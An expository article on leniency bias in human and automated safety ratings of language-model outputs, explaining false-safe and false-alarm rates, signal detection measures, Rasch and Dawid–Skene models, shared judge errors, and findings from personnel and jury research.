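# Leniency bias when people rate harmful AI outputs without guidance

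## What leniency bias is and how people rate harmful outputs

Leniency bias is a systematic tendency to judge things more favourably than a trusted standard justifies. In safety testing of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a lenient rater underestimates how harmful a model's outputs are by that standard. The opposite tendency is severity bias. Developers and researchers use human ratings to estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice, abuses people or helps with a crime, so either bias distorts their estimates. Leniency is a particular worry when lay raters, who have no training in an output's subject, haven't been told what to look for.

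### From an output to a label

In a safety rating, a rater reads a prompt, the text a user sends, along with the model's output and answers a question about them on some scale. A rule then combines several raters' answers into one label. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is typical. Two contracted companies had three raters mark each sampled prompt and response as "violating" or "nonviolating" under a written standard, and a simple majority decided the label.

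In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) assessed the safety of chatbot conversations by asking raters separately about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. Raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to each question, and a single "Yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. This gives a hesitant rater more chances to flag a conversation than one overall question would.

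Rating scales also differ between studies. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators with safety evaluation experience rated outputs from 0, "Completely Unsafe", to 5, "Completely Safe". *SHARD* (2026) had crowdworkers pick the more harmless of two responses or declare a tie. This format cannot reveal leniency, because a rater may rank two harmful responses correctly while thinking both are fine. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) first asked whether a behaviour was present and only then how strong it was, from 1 to 4. This separates raters who miss a behaviour from those who notice it but underrate its strength.

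Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, who kept 104 raters for each of 350 conversations. *BabelSafe* (2026) used ten per item. Single raters matched the dataset's label, which a language model had generated, for 72.6% of responses, and the majority vote matched it for 82.7%. Voting helps because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. If seven in ten raters overlook the same danger, the final label will miss it too.

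The most visible use of such labels is a safety score, which *AILuminate* computes as the percentage of responses that violate the standard. Its top grade requires 0.1% or less. According to Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, human labels are also used to train reward models, which learn from human preferences what to encourage in a language model during training, and safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which learn to sort safe text from unsafe. Practitioners usually treat disagreement among raters as noise and average it away, they add, but averaging does not correct leniency bias.

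The third use of human ratings is to check automated judges, the language models and classifiers that now do most of the labelling because people are too slow and expensive. In *AILuminate*, an ensemble of models labels the benchmark responses, and a small number of human ratings help to tune and test the ensemble. If those ratings are lenient, the problem is hard to notice, because an automated judge that has picked up the same leniency will look accurate.

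### An older problem in personnel rating

Psychologists first met this problem in supervisors' ratings of employees, long before chatbots. Kingsbury warned of "high markers" and "low markers" in 1922. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 handbook by Bingham and Freyd, recommended giving a 5 to the top 10% of all ratings, a 4 to the next 20%, a 3 to the middle 40%, and so on down. Under this method, a judge who overrates the whole group doesn't raise its final scores.

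The word "lenient" seems to come from a 1929 article by Kneeland, who used it for raters who "rate well above the midpoint of the scales used". Ford added "severe" two years later. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) recounts this history and reviews more than twenty articles from three psychology journals. Saal and colleagues found four different definitions of leniency and three ways of measuring it: how far the average rating was above the midpoint, how much raters' averages differed from one another, and how skewed the distribution of ratings was.

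These measures can contradict each other on the same data. Suppose half the raters mark everybody high and half mark everybody low. The overall average is at the midpoint, which suggests no leniency, but the gap between the two groups suggests a great deal. Saal and colleagues had also seen a conflict in real data, from police sergeants who rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form did better on the average rating and on differences between raters, while the other did better on lopsidedness.

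### Lenient compared with what?

The confusion comes from what ratings are compared against. Kneeland used the midpoint of the scale, and McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, points out that this assumes the employees under review are average as a group. That may not hold at a firm that hires carefully, and the assumption is even worse for language models. If 99 of a model's 100 outputs are harmless, a good rater's average should be close to the safe end of the scale, but the midpoint test would classify that rater as lenient. The 1926 remedy fails for the same reason, since it would give the lowest mark to a tenth of the outputs no matter how harmless they were.

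Leniency can also be measured by comparing raters with each other. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three automated judges of chatbots' psychological safety on the same material. Gemini was the most lenient, with an average score of 4.56, followed by GPT-5 at 4.05 and Claude at 3.67. But these averages are equally compatible with Gemini being right and the other two too harsh, or with all three being too lenient. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared raters using statistical models of their severity and found that nine language models differed systematically from human raters of hate speech, but this method doesn't show which side is correct either.

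The remaining option is to compare ratings with a reference label, a judgement we have independent reason to trust, usually the consensus of experts. McNeal calls comparison with an employee's true performance the gold standard, but concedes that researchers can only estimate true performance. One common estimate averages the ratings of several experts who observe under ideal conditions. Expert labels of harm are also estimates that can be wrong, and experts sometimes disagree badly about what is harmful.

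Even so, safety evaluation needs to compare ratings with a reference label, because only a reference label can show whether a dangerous output got through. Leniency bias in safety ratings therefore means systematically rating outputs as less harmful than their reference labels indicate. A single missed danger doesn't meet this definition, because the errors have to lean toward leniency across many outputs.

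### Counting the errors

Once there is a reference label, a yes-or-no rating can go wrong in two ways. The false-safe rate is the share of outputs harmful by the reference label that the rater calls safe. The false-alarm rate is the share of outputs safe by the reference label that the rater calls harmful. (Statisticians will know them as one minus sensitivity and one minus specificity.)

*PowerBench* (2026) is a benchmark of how models respond to requests that would shift power. It compares an automated judge's ratings with a reference label, which is the majority view of five human annotators.

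| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: harmful** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Annotators: safe** | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| **Total** | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 54 of 60 responses (90%), but it missed all six harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate was zero and its false-safe rate was 100%, the same result as labeling every response safe. Six harmful responses is a tiny sample, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so 100% is not a reliable estimate of the judge's long-run false-safe rate. The counts still show why plain agreement is a poor test when harm is rare.

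Chi and colleagues found a milder case of leniency among human raters. They showed 94 American adults, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, chatbot replies to people in distress. One behaviour they studied was endorsement, where the chatbot agrees with the user's account of events or verdict on other people. Of 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both identified, the lay majority caught 18. Their false-safe rate was therefore 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 25% to 58%, while their false-alarm rate was 14%. Endorsement is only a stand-in for harm, since agreeing with someone is often appropriate, but the lay raters fairly clearly erred towards missing it.

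In other studies, people err towards severity. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) asked participants in eleven languages to check items that its templates had labelled harmful or benign. They confirmed 273 of 300 harmful labels but only 196 of 300 benign ones. They often rejected a benign label because they thought a fictional or softened scenario still carried harmful intent. Some of the disputes reflect faulty items, and others reflect different readings of the rubric (the written guide to scoring). The figures are only descriptive because each language had just one or two participants.

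Neither rate is much use alone. At the lay rates from Chi and colleagues, a rater misses 40% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 14% of safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the rater misses 20 and wrongly flags 133, so the model appears to produce 163 harmful outputs, more than three times the true number. If 500 are harmful, the same rater misses 200, wrongly flags 70, and reports 370, which makes the model look safer than it is. Signal detection theory provides the tools to determine whether such a rater demands too much evidence of harm or cannot tell harmful outputs from safe ones.

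### Errors that resemble leniency

A halo effect, which Thorndike described in 1920, occurs when a general impression influences judgements that should be separate. Raters might judge an answer safer than it is because it is courteous and well organised. The halo effect can make raters lenient towards polished outputs, but it would also make them rate a rude, harmless answer too harshly, which a rater who was simply lenient would not do.

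Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of a scale. Such a rater scores bad outputs too high and good ones too low, for example giving a 2 to an output that deserves 0 and a 3 to one that deserves 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from range restriction, where ratings bunch together anywhere on the scale. *aipsy-judge* found that its automated judges' ratings for consistency of tone bunched between 4 and 5. Bunching at the favourable end looks just like leniency, but the ratings are accurate if the outputs were all good.

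Unlike random error, leniency has a consistent direction. A rater who is always one point too kind and a rater who is one point too kind half the time and one point too harsh the other half are both off by one point on average, but only the first is lenient. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) therefore reports both the average size of the error and a signed bias, which shows its direction, when it compares an automated grader with four computer science students. The grader rated helpfulness slightly lower than the students did.

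The hardest case is a rater who understands an output and sincerely holds a looser standard. This rater may believe that adults are entitled to blunt information about risky hobbies, but looks the same as a careless rater in a table of counts. Aroyo and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for such differences and treat them as diversity of opinion. Jafari and colleagues found that even three psychiatrists with a shared rubric rated according to different clinical philosophies. Calling a rater biased presumes that the reference label is correct, which needs to be argued for on contested questions.

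### Two kinds of missing guidance

Guidance is anything that directs a rater's judgement: definitions, rubrics, worked examples, training, background facts or hints. A rater "without guidance" may lack instruction in how to judge harm or information about the output they are judging.

Ratings depend partly on how well the rater knows the subject. If a chatbot recommends grapes as a treat for dogs, a rater who doesn't know that grapes can poison dogs sees friendly advice and marks it safe, even though they would agree that poisoning a dog is harmful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own raters, who were recruited through Prolific, were not experts in finance or healthcare, and may have judged the surface of the text. Ignorance can also produce false alarms, as when a rater who doesn't know that a process is a running program is alarmed by routine computer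 advice on how to "kill a child process".

The other is knowledge of what counts as harmful. If every engineer in a short story is a man and every nurse a woman, a rater needs no expertise to notice the pattern, but may not know whether it counts as harmful stereotyping. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) put roughly that question to raters as a single yes or no, with instructions to expect their backgrounds to affect the answer. By contrast, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, provide a written specification for each of 84 categories of harm, setting out which behaviours violate it and which are permissible.

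Raters need a clear definition to judge stereotyping, and veterinary knowledge to judge advice about feeding grapes to a dog. *AILuminate* shows how a rule about what to label can affect the knowledge raters need. For medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, it tells annotators to check only whether a response gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, and to ignore whether the advice appears to be true. Raters then don't need medical knowledge, which makes it easier to label responses consistently. But a rater who follows the rules correctly can pass a response that contains false medical advice and a proper disclaimer, and that label is false-safe when compared with a doctor's view of the response.

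## Measuring leniency and telling it apart from ignorance

A rater who misses 40% of harmful outputs may notice the dangers but think them too slight to flag, or may not notice them at all. Stricter instructions would help in the first case, but in the second the rater needs better knowledge. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a guide to the standard method for separating the two causes, gives the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to reject an item, and remedies for that would fail if they were instead getting worse at spotting faults.

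### Discrimination and threshold

Applied to safety ratings, signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the rater a weaker or stronger impression of harm. Harmful outputs make a stronger impression on average than harmless ones, but some harmless outputs seem worse than some harmful ones. The rater flags an output if the impression exceeds their threshold. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that no rule fixes this threshold. People choose it themselves, though instructions and incentives can move it.

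Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that harmful and safe outputs make, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the neutral point halfway between those averages. Both can be calculated from the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that the rater flags (one minus the false-safe rate):

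d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell harmful outputs from safe ones. The threshold c is positive exactly when the false-safe rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so a positive c indicates leniency and a negative c indicates severity. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

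Suppose two raters each judge the same 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged, of 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Safe outputs flagged, of 800 | 40 | 240 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| Threshold, c | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Agreement with reference labels | 88% | 68% |

Each rater misses 80 harmful outputs. Rater A can tell harmful from safe fairly well but demands a lot of evidence before flagging an output, so A is lenient. Rater B's threshold is close to neutral, and B misses harm mostly because harmful and safe outputs look alike to B. If both moved to a neutral threshold of 0, A would catch 46 more harmful outputs but raise 97 more false alarms, while B would catch only 10 more and raise 39 more false alarms.

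Percentage agreement mixes leniency with ignorance. In Wixted's example, two people take a memory test, and one gets 84% right while the other gets 74%. Both discriminate equally well (d′ = 2.0), and the lower scorer is just more willing to say "yes".

Instructions often move the threshold without improving discrimination much. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar when 13 language models decided whether to refuse requests. Average c was 0.55 when the instructions prioritized answering and 0.30 when they prioritized refusing, and every model shifted in the same direction. Effects on discrimination were smaller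 and varied between models. Refusing a request is a different task from rating an output, but the result is a reason to check whether stricter instructions have made raters better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones or just more willing to flag outputs.

A positive threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, because a rater who is reluctant to flag gets more answers right when safe outputs are common. According to a formula in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, the threshold that maximises correct answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that an output is safe, divided by d′. With four safe outputs for every harmful one, this is 0.73 for Rater A, almost exactly A's current threshold. B's best threshold would be 1.78, at which B would flag about 8% of harmful outputs and hardly any safe ones. An evaluator who pays raters for agreement therefore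 encourages leniency, especially among those who know least. But if missing a harmful output is four times as bad as flagging a safe one, the best threshold for both raters is 0.

### Applying the formulas to published error rates

Language models used as raters can differ far more in threshold than in discrimination. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets. The published error rates for hate speech imply a d′ of 1.2 for Zephyr and 1.4 for both Mistral and Qwen, so the models told hateful tweets from harmless ones about equally well. Their thresholds were 0.1 for Zephyr, −0.95 for Mistral and −0.8 for Qwen. Mistral, which had the lowest threshold, wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets.

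Zephyr was close to neutral on hate speech but very lenient on offensive language, where it missed 73% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others (d′ 1.3, c 1.2). A rater's leniency on one kind of harm may not carry over to another.

Comparing totals would have hidden Zephyr's errors on hate speech. It labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, the same share as in the reference labels, but it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones.

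Chi and colleagues asked lay raters to spot endorsement in chatbot replies. These raters fall between Raters A and B, with a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.4. Across the plausible range for their false-safe rate, c stays between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. They leaned towards leniency and also had some trouble recognising the behaviour.

Such calculations assume that the impressions made by harmful and safe outputs follow normal curves with equal spread. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this assumption can be tested with ratings on a longer scale but not with yes-or-no answers. If it fails, d′ changes with the threshold even when the rater's ability stays the same.

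The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of harmful responses and to the number of safe ones. This can mislead when counts are small. It gives the *PowerBench* judge, which called every response safe, a d′ of about 0.9 only because there were far more safe responses than harmful ones. Those verdicts are consistent with both an extremely lenient judge and one that can't tell harmful responses from safe ones.

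A test of only harmful outputs can't tell leniency apart from ignorance, because a rater who flags everything would get a perfect score. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake".

### What raters do when they don't know

Ignorance makes raters lenient only if they tend to say "safe" when they don't know. To see this, imagine a rater who recognises a share k of harmful outputs and flags them. For every other output, harmful or safe, the rater falls back on a default answer, which is "harmful" with probability g and "safe" the rest of the time. This gives:

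false-safe rate = (1 − k) × (1 − g)

false-alarm rate = g

Suppose the rater recognises 60% of the 200 harmful outputs. If they default to "safe" on the rest, they miss 80 harmful outputs and raise no false alarms, which is pure leniency. If they default to "harmful", they miss nothing but wrongly flag all 800 safe outputs. If they toss a coin, they miss 40 and wrongly flag 400 on average. Raters following these three strategies are equally ignorant and fall back on a default equally often, but their defaults lead to different errors.

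An evaluator can write a default into the instructions. One of Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts told models, "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". Raters who aren't given a default have to use their own.

Memory researchers use a fuller version called the two-high-threshold model, which *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* sets out. It assumes that people recognise some items of both kinds and guess the rest. If a rater recognises the same share of harmful and safe outputs, that share is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the probability of defaulting to "harmful" is the false-alarm rate divided by the unrecognised share. These formulas appear in *‘Forget me (not)?’*, a study of deliberate forgetting. Rater A recognises 55% of outputs and calls 11% of the rest "harmful", while Rater B recognises 30% and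 calls 43% of the rest "harmful".

Under both the guessing model and signal detection theory, A is the better informed rater and the more inclined to say "safe", but the explanations for A's 80 misses differ. Under signal detection theory, A got some impression of harm from these outputs but needed a stronger one to call them harmful. Under the guessing model, A recognised no harm in them and guessed "safe". Both explanations fit a single pair of error rates, so a high d′ and a positive c don't prove that a rater saw the danger in the outputs they missed.

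*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* found that signal detection theory fitted better than a guessing model in 18 of 19 sets of judgements about which way an image was tilted. But the guessing model is probably more realistic for harms that depend on a single fact, because people tend either to know a fact, such as that grapes are poisonous to dogs, or not to know it, whereas a tilt can be more or less visible.

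### Many-facet Rasch: a severity term for each rater

Everything so far has required reference labels, which are expensive. Two older statistical models work from the ratings alone by comparing raters with one another. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates how harsh each rater is while allowing for the fact that different raters see different outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its equation:

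log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it, such as 4 over 3 on a five-point scale. On the right, θ is the quality that the scale measures in the output, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the question, λ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to reach category k.

The analyst starts with a table showing who gave which score to which output on which question. Raters must overlap on some outputs, or be linked through other raters, so that the model can separate a harsh rater from one who received bad outputs. Software then searches for the values of θ, δ, λ and τ that best fit the scores. This gives an estimate for each output, adjusted for who rated it, and a severity for each rater. If an average rater would choose the higher of two categories half the time, a rater whose λ is one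 unit above average would choose it 27% of the time, and one whose λ is one unit below average would choose it 73% of the time.

A rater with a high "severity", λ, rarely gives high scores. In a school exam, that means the marker is strict, but when high scores stand for more harm, it means the rater is lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol code their hate speech ratings this way, with higher scores for more hateful speech. They estimated θ and δ from human ratings, then kept those values fixed and placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine had a lower λ than the median human, meaning that they reported hatefulness more readily.

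The standard model gives each rater one constant severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes this assumption as potentially unrealistic. People may become harsher or more lenient as they work, or rate some subjects more harshly than others. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary with the group that a comment targeted, 82 of 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily when they targeted Muslims, and most did so less readily when they targeted gay people.

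### Dawid–Skene: an error table for each rater

Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, estimates a complete table of errors for each rater instead of a single severity. With two labels, this amounts to a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The analyst needs verdicts from several raters on the same outputs, and then typically proceeds as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each output as its provisional label.
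2. Count how often each rater departs from the provisional labels, separately for harmful and safe outputs.
3. Use these error rates, and the estimated share of harmful outputs, to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting each output by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

The third step gives more weight to more reliable raters. Suppose that a fifth of all outputs are harmful and that the model has correctly estimated the error rates of Raters A and B. A majority vote would treat any disagreement between them as a tie, but an output is 63% likely to be harmful if only A flags it and 17% likely if only B does.

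Dawid–Skene can give noticeably different results from a majority vote. *STABLEVAL* (2026) applied both methods to 2,547 items labelled for abuse in conversations with the chatbot E.L.I.Z.A. The score was 0.186 under Dawid–Skene and 0.154 under majority vote. Without reference labels, we cannot tell which score is closer to the truth.

Dawid–Skene can describe a rater who often misses harm but almost never raises a false alarm. But *AGORA* (2026) notes that the model requires K(K − 1) numbers per rater for a scale with K categories, which is 30 for a scale from 0 to 5. The model also has no term for how difficult an output is to judge, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. Two raters' votes alone aren't enough for the model to work. With yes-or-no verdicts, they produce three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for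 each rater and the share of harmful outputs.

Even with many raters, the votes don't show which group of outputs is harmful. *BayesPath* (2026), which uses the model to identify tissue in microscope slides, explains that votes determine the error tables only up to swapping the answer labels, so the model fits just as well if "harmful" and "safe" are switched throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees with the majority, which is sensible only if the majority is usually right.

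### When the whole panel is lenient

Neither model can detect a leniency that all the raters share. In the Rasch equation, only the difference between θ and λ affects the ratings. If high scores stand for harm, adding one unit to every rater's λ makes the whole panel more lenient, and adding one unit to every output's θ makes all the outputs more harmful. Making both changes together leaves every predicted rating the same. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the raters' average λ to zero, but that only assumes that the panel as a whole is neutral.

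Dawid–Skene fails in a different way. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, suppose that 120 of the 200 harmful ones are obviously dangerous, while recognizing the other 80 as harmful requires medical knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Each rater independently flags 95% of the obvious dangers and 5% of everything else, including the 80 medical ones. The outputs then fall into two groups, 120 that raters usually flag and 880 that they rarely flag. Given enough votes, the model would estimate that 12% of outputs are harmful and that each rater misses 5% of them, when in fact 20% are harmful and each rater misses 41%. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem, because the model fits these votes perfectly.

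Any two of the raters give the same verdict on 90.5% of outputs. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance and has a maximum of 1, is 0.64, which many researchers would consider good. High agreement shows that raters apply similar standards and have similar knowledge, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because raters who lack the same knowledge will agree about the outputs they all misjudge.

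Automated judges can share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas if they had erred independently, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. The shared errors also leaned in one direction, with about half involving a contradiction that wasn't there. This was a language task, so it doesn't show how often judges share errors about harm.

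Dawid–Skene and other weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli's panel lost to these shared errors, even when given the correct answers. Reweighting votes cannot correct a mistake that every judge made.

Judging raters by agreement can penalize an accurate rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated human annotators with a bias that a language model didn't share. The better model agreed with them less as a result, and three tests of whether it could replace a human passed it only about 90% of the time.

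One response is to add the dependence between raters to the model. Epidemiologists have tried this with diagnostic tests, which they often assess without knowing who is ill. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, report that different ways of modelling the dependence lead to substantially different accuracy estimates, and that ten or fewer tests are usually too few to tell which model is right. They concluded from their own work on a parasitic disease that researchers need confirmed diagnoses for some patients, especially when the disease is rare. Safety evaluators are in much the same position, since harmful outputs are usually rare and most panels have far fewer than ten raters.

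### Tests for a running evaluation

The most direct test is to mix outputs with known answers into the raters' ordinary work without telling them which ones these are. They should include both harmful and safe outputs, so that the evaluator can calculate each rater's d′ and c. Spreading them throughout the project also shows whether raters become more lenient over time. The known answers can also help fit the statistical models. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and images in videos, fixed the known answers in its Dawid–Skene model and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates.

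Seeded items help only if they resemble the harms that raters might miss. If an evaluator seeded the panel above with obvious dangers, the raters would catch 95% of them and appear excellent. The people who choose the answers can also miss the same harms as the raters. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that estimates of judges' errors are then "silently wrong". It proposes a way to measure the overlap, but every real panel tested failed the preliminary checks. For now, evaluators mostly have to rely on choosing people with different knowledge to write the answers.

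Seeding more harmful items gives a more precise estimate of a rater's hit rate. If the hit rate is about 60%, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way with 30 harmful items and about 10 with 100. But too many can change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, participants looking for faces and houses in images had an average c of 0.15 when 25% of the images contained a target and −0.13 when 75% did. If raters of harmful outputs react the same way, a batch with many seeded harmful items will make them look stricter than they are in normal work.

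An expert-labelled overlap sample avoids some of these problems because it uses outputs from the evaluation itself. Experts label a random sample without seeing the raters' verdicts, and the evaluator compares their labels with the raters'. The sample must include outputs that the raters called safe, because checking only flagged outputs would reveal false alarms but no missed harm. Rater A passed 840 outputs, 80 of them harmful, so a random sample of 100 passed outputs would contain about ten misses.

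An overlap sample can also reveal severity. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of language models with its author's labels on 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 97.4% of the translations the author considered faulty, but also flagged about a third of the valid ones. The author deliberately included many difficult cases, so the sample shows which way the panel erred but not how common errors were overall.

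The next step is to split error rates by domain, because different patterns can produce the same overall rates. Suppose half of Rater A's harmful outputs were abusive messages and half were bad medical advice. A might have caught 60 of 100 in each group, which would suggest a generally high threshold. But A might instead have caught 95 of the abusive messages and only 25 of the pieces of medical advice. With a false-alarm rate of 5% in both groups, d′ would be 3.3 and the threshold, c, would be 0 for abuse, while for medical advice d′ would be 1.0 and c would be 1.2. This second pattern points to a rater whose standards are fine but who knows little about medicine and assumes that unfamiliar advice is safe.

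It also helps to split automated judges' errors by the model that wrote the output. *RADAR* (2025) describes judges as having a higher threshold for flagging content from their own model family, and therefore missing more of its harmful responses.

Giving raters a "cannot judge" option makes some of their ignorance visible. A rater who would otherwise have guessed "safe" can choose it instead, and the evaluator can pass the output to an expert. Evaluators should count these answers separately, because treating them as "safe" would restore the lenient default. The option works only for raters who realise that they don't know, so someone who has never heard that grapes are dangerous to dogs will see no reason to use it. In such cases, an evaluator can tell the rater the missing fact and ask again. A rater who changes the verdict to "harmful" lacked knowledge, while one who still says "safe"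 may have a looser standard.

Finally, the evaluator can show raters pairs of outputs, one harmful and one safe, and ask which is more harmful. Wixted notes that this removes the threshold from the task, since the rater only has to choose the output that gives the stronger impression of harm. If signal detection theory's assumptions hold, Rater A would choose correctly in about 91% of pairs and Rater B in about 71%. A rater who does well on pairs but often passes the same harmful outputs when they appear alone can tell harmful from safe but sets the threshold for calling an output harmful too high.

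## Experiments on why raters give favourable scores

Psychologists usually studied what makes raters generous by changing one feature of the task and checking whether the scores went up. Their raters judged employees and criminal defendants. In newer experiments, raters judge text from language models, but nearly always for correctness or quality rather than harm.

### Ratings with consequences

In 1951, Taylor and Wherry suggested that supervisors give higher ratings when the ratings decide pay or promotion than when they serve only research or staff development. A supervisor who gives an honest low mark may cost a subordinate a raise and then has to deliver the bad news. Later studies split about evenly on whether the idea held. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of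 57,775.

Ratings for pay or promotion were on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research, or about a third (0.32) after correcting for unreliability in the ratings. At the corrected size, the average rating for pay or promotion would be higher than about 63% of the ratings for research. But the effect varied widely between studies, and chance explained only 2% of the variation. Much of the rest seems to depend on how real the situation was.

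| Setting | Effect of purpose, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 0.41 |
| Laboratory | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Live observation of the person | 0.41 |
| Written description of the person | 0.15 |
| Video of the person | −0.04 |
| Rating a subordinate | 0.40 |
| Rating a superior | 0.09 |

The laboratory average comes from only six studies, the average for written descriptions from four and the average for video from two. The type of scale may matter too. The effect was 0.34 on ordinary graphic scales and 0.03 on scales that describe the behaviour each score stands for, but only two studies used the second type and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

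A crowdworker rating a chatbot's output is much like a student rating an imaginary employee. Neither will ever meet the subject of the rating, so its purpose probably has little effect on them. An engineer who rates their own company's model just before release is more like a manager, since a bad score could delay the launch and annoy colleagues. The meta-analysis doesn't cover that case, though the finding seems most likely to apply there.

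The meta-analysis also had no equivalent of a reference label. It compared two sets of ratings, which shows that stakes raise scores but not which scores were more accurate. Jawahar and Williams call the ratings for pay and promotion "artificially high" because they assume, plausibly, that managers are more honest when ratings are confidential.

### How sure a rater has to be

Courts give criminal jurors an explicit threshold for conviction, which is proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers running mock juries had noticed that factions favouring acquittal tended to win more often than equally large factions favouring conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, tested whether the standard of proof was responsible. They told some participants to apply reasonable doubt and others to apply "preponderance of evidence", which only requires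 guilt to be more likely than not. Some participants then deliberated in groups of four, initially split two against two. Others worked alone and thought of arguments for each verdict.

Groups using the reasonable doubt standard drifted towards acquittal, while groups using preponderance of evidence did not drift either way. Members of the deliberating groups also became more lenient in their own opinions, but people who worked through the arguments alone did not. In a companion experiment, the drift was about as strong among community members as among college students.

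The evidence from real juries is mixed. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, studied 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Of the juries that lacked a two-thirds majority on their first vote, 75% convicted, which suggests severity. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the way field studies coded their data may hide leniency. They reanalysed three such studies and found a drift towards acquittal, though weaker than in mock juries.

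Trials also let us compare lay people with an expert. In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. *Judge jury agreement in criminal cases* reports that juries acquitted where the judge would have convicted much more often than the reverse. If the judge's view is the reference label, the juries were lenient. But Kalven and Zeisel attributed the disagreements partly to different interpretations of reasonable doubt, so the disagreements don't show that jurors understood the evidence less well than judges.

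The drift towards acquittal probably doesn't carry over to most safety ratings, because raters usually vote alone, but it could affect panels that settle disagreements by discussion. The standard of proof matters for safety ratings too. Rater A from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.9 and judges 1,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful. If A flags every output that is more likely harmful than not, A will catch about 117 of the 200 and raise about 37 false alarms. If A flags only outputs that are at least 90% likely to be harmful, one reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", A will catch only about 35 and raise about two false alarms.

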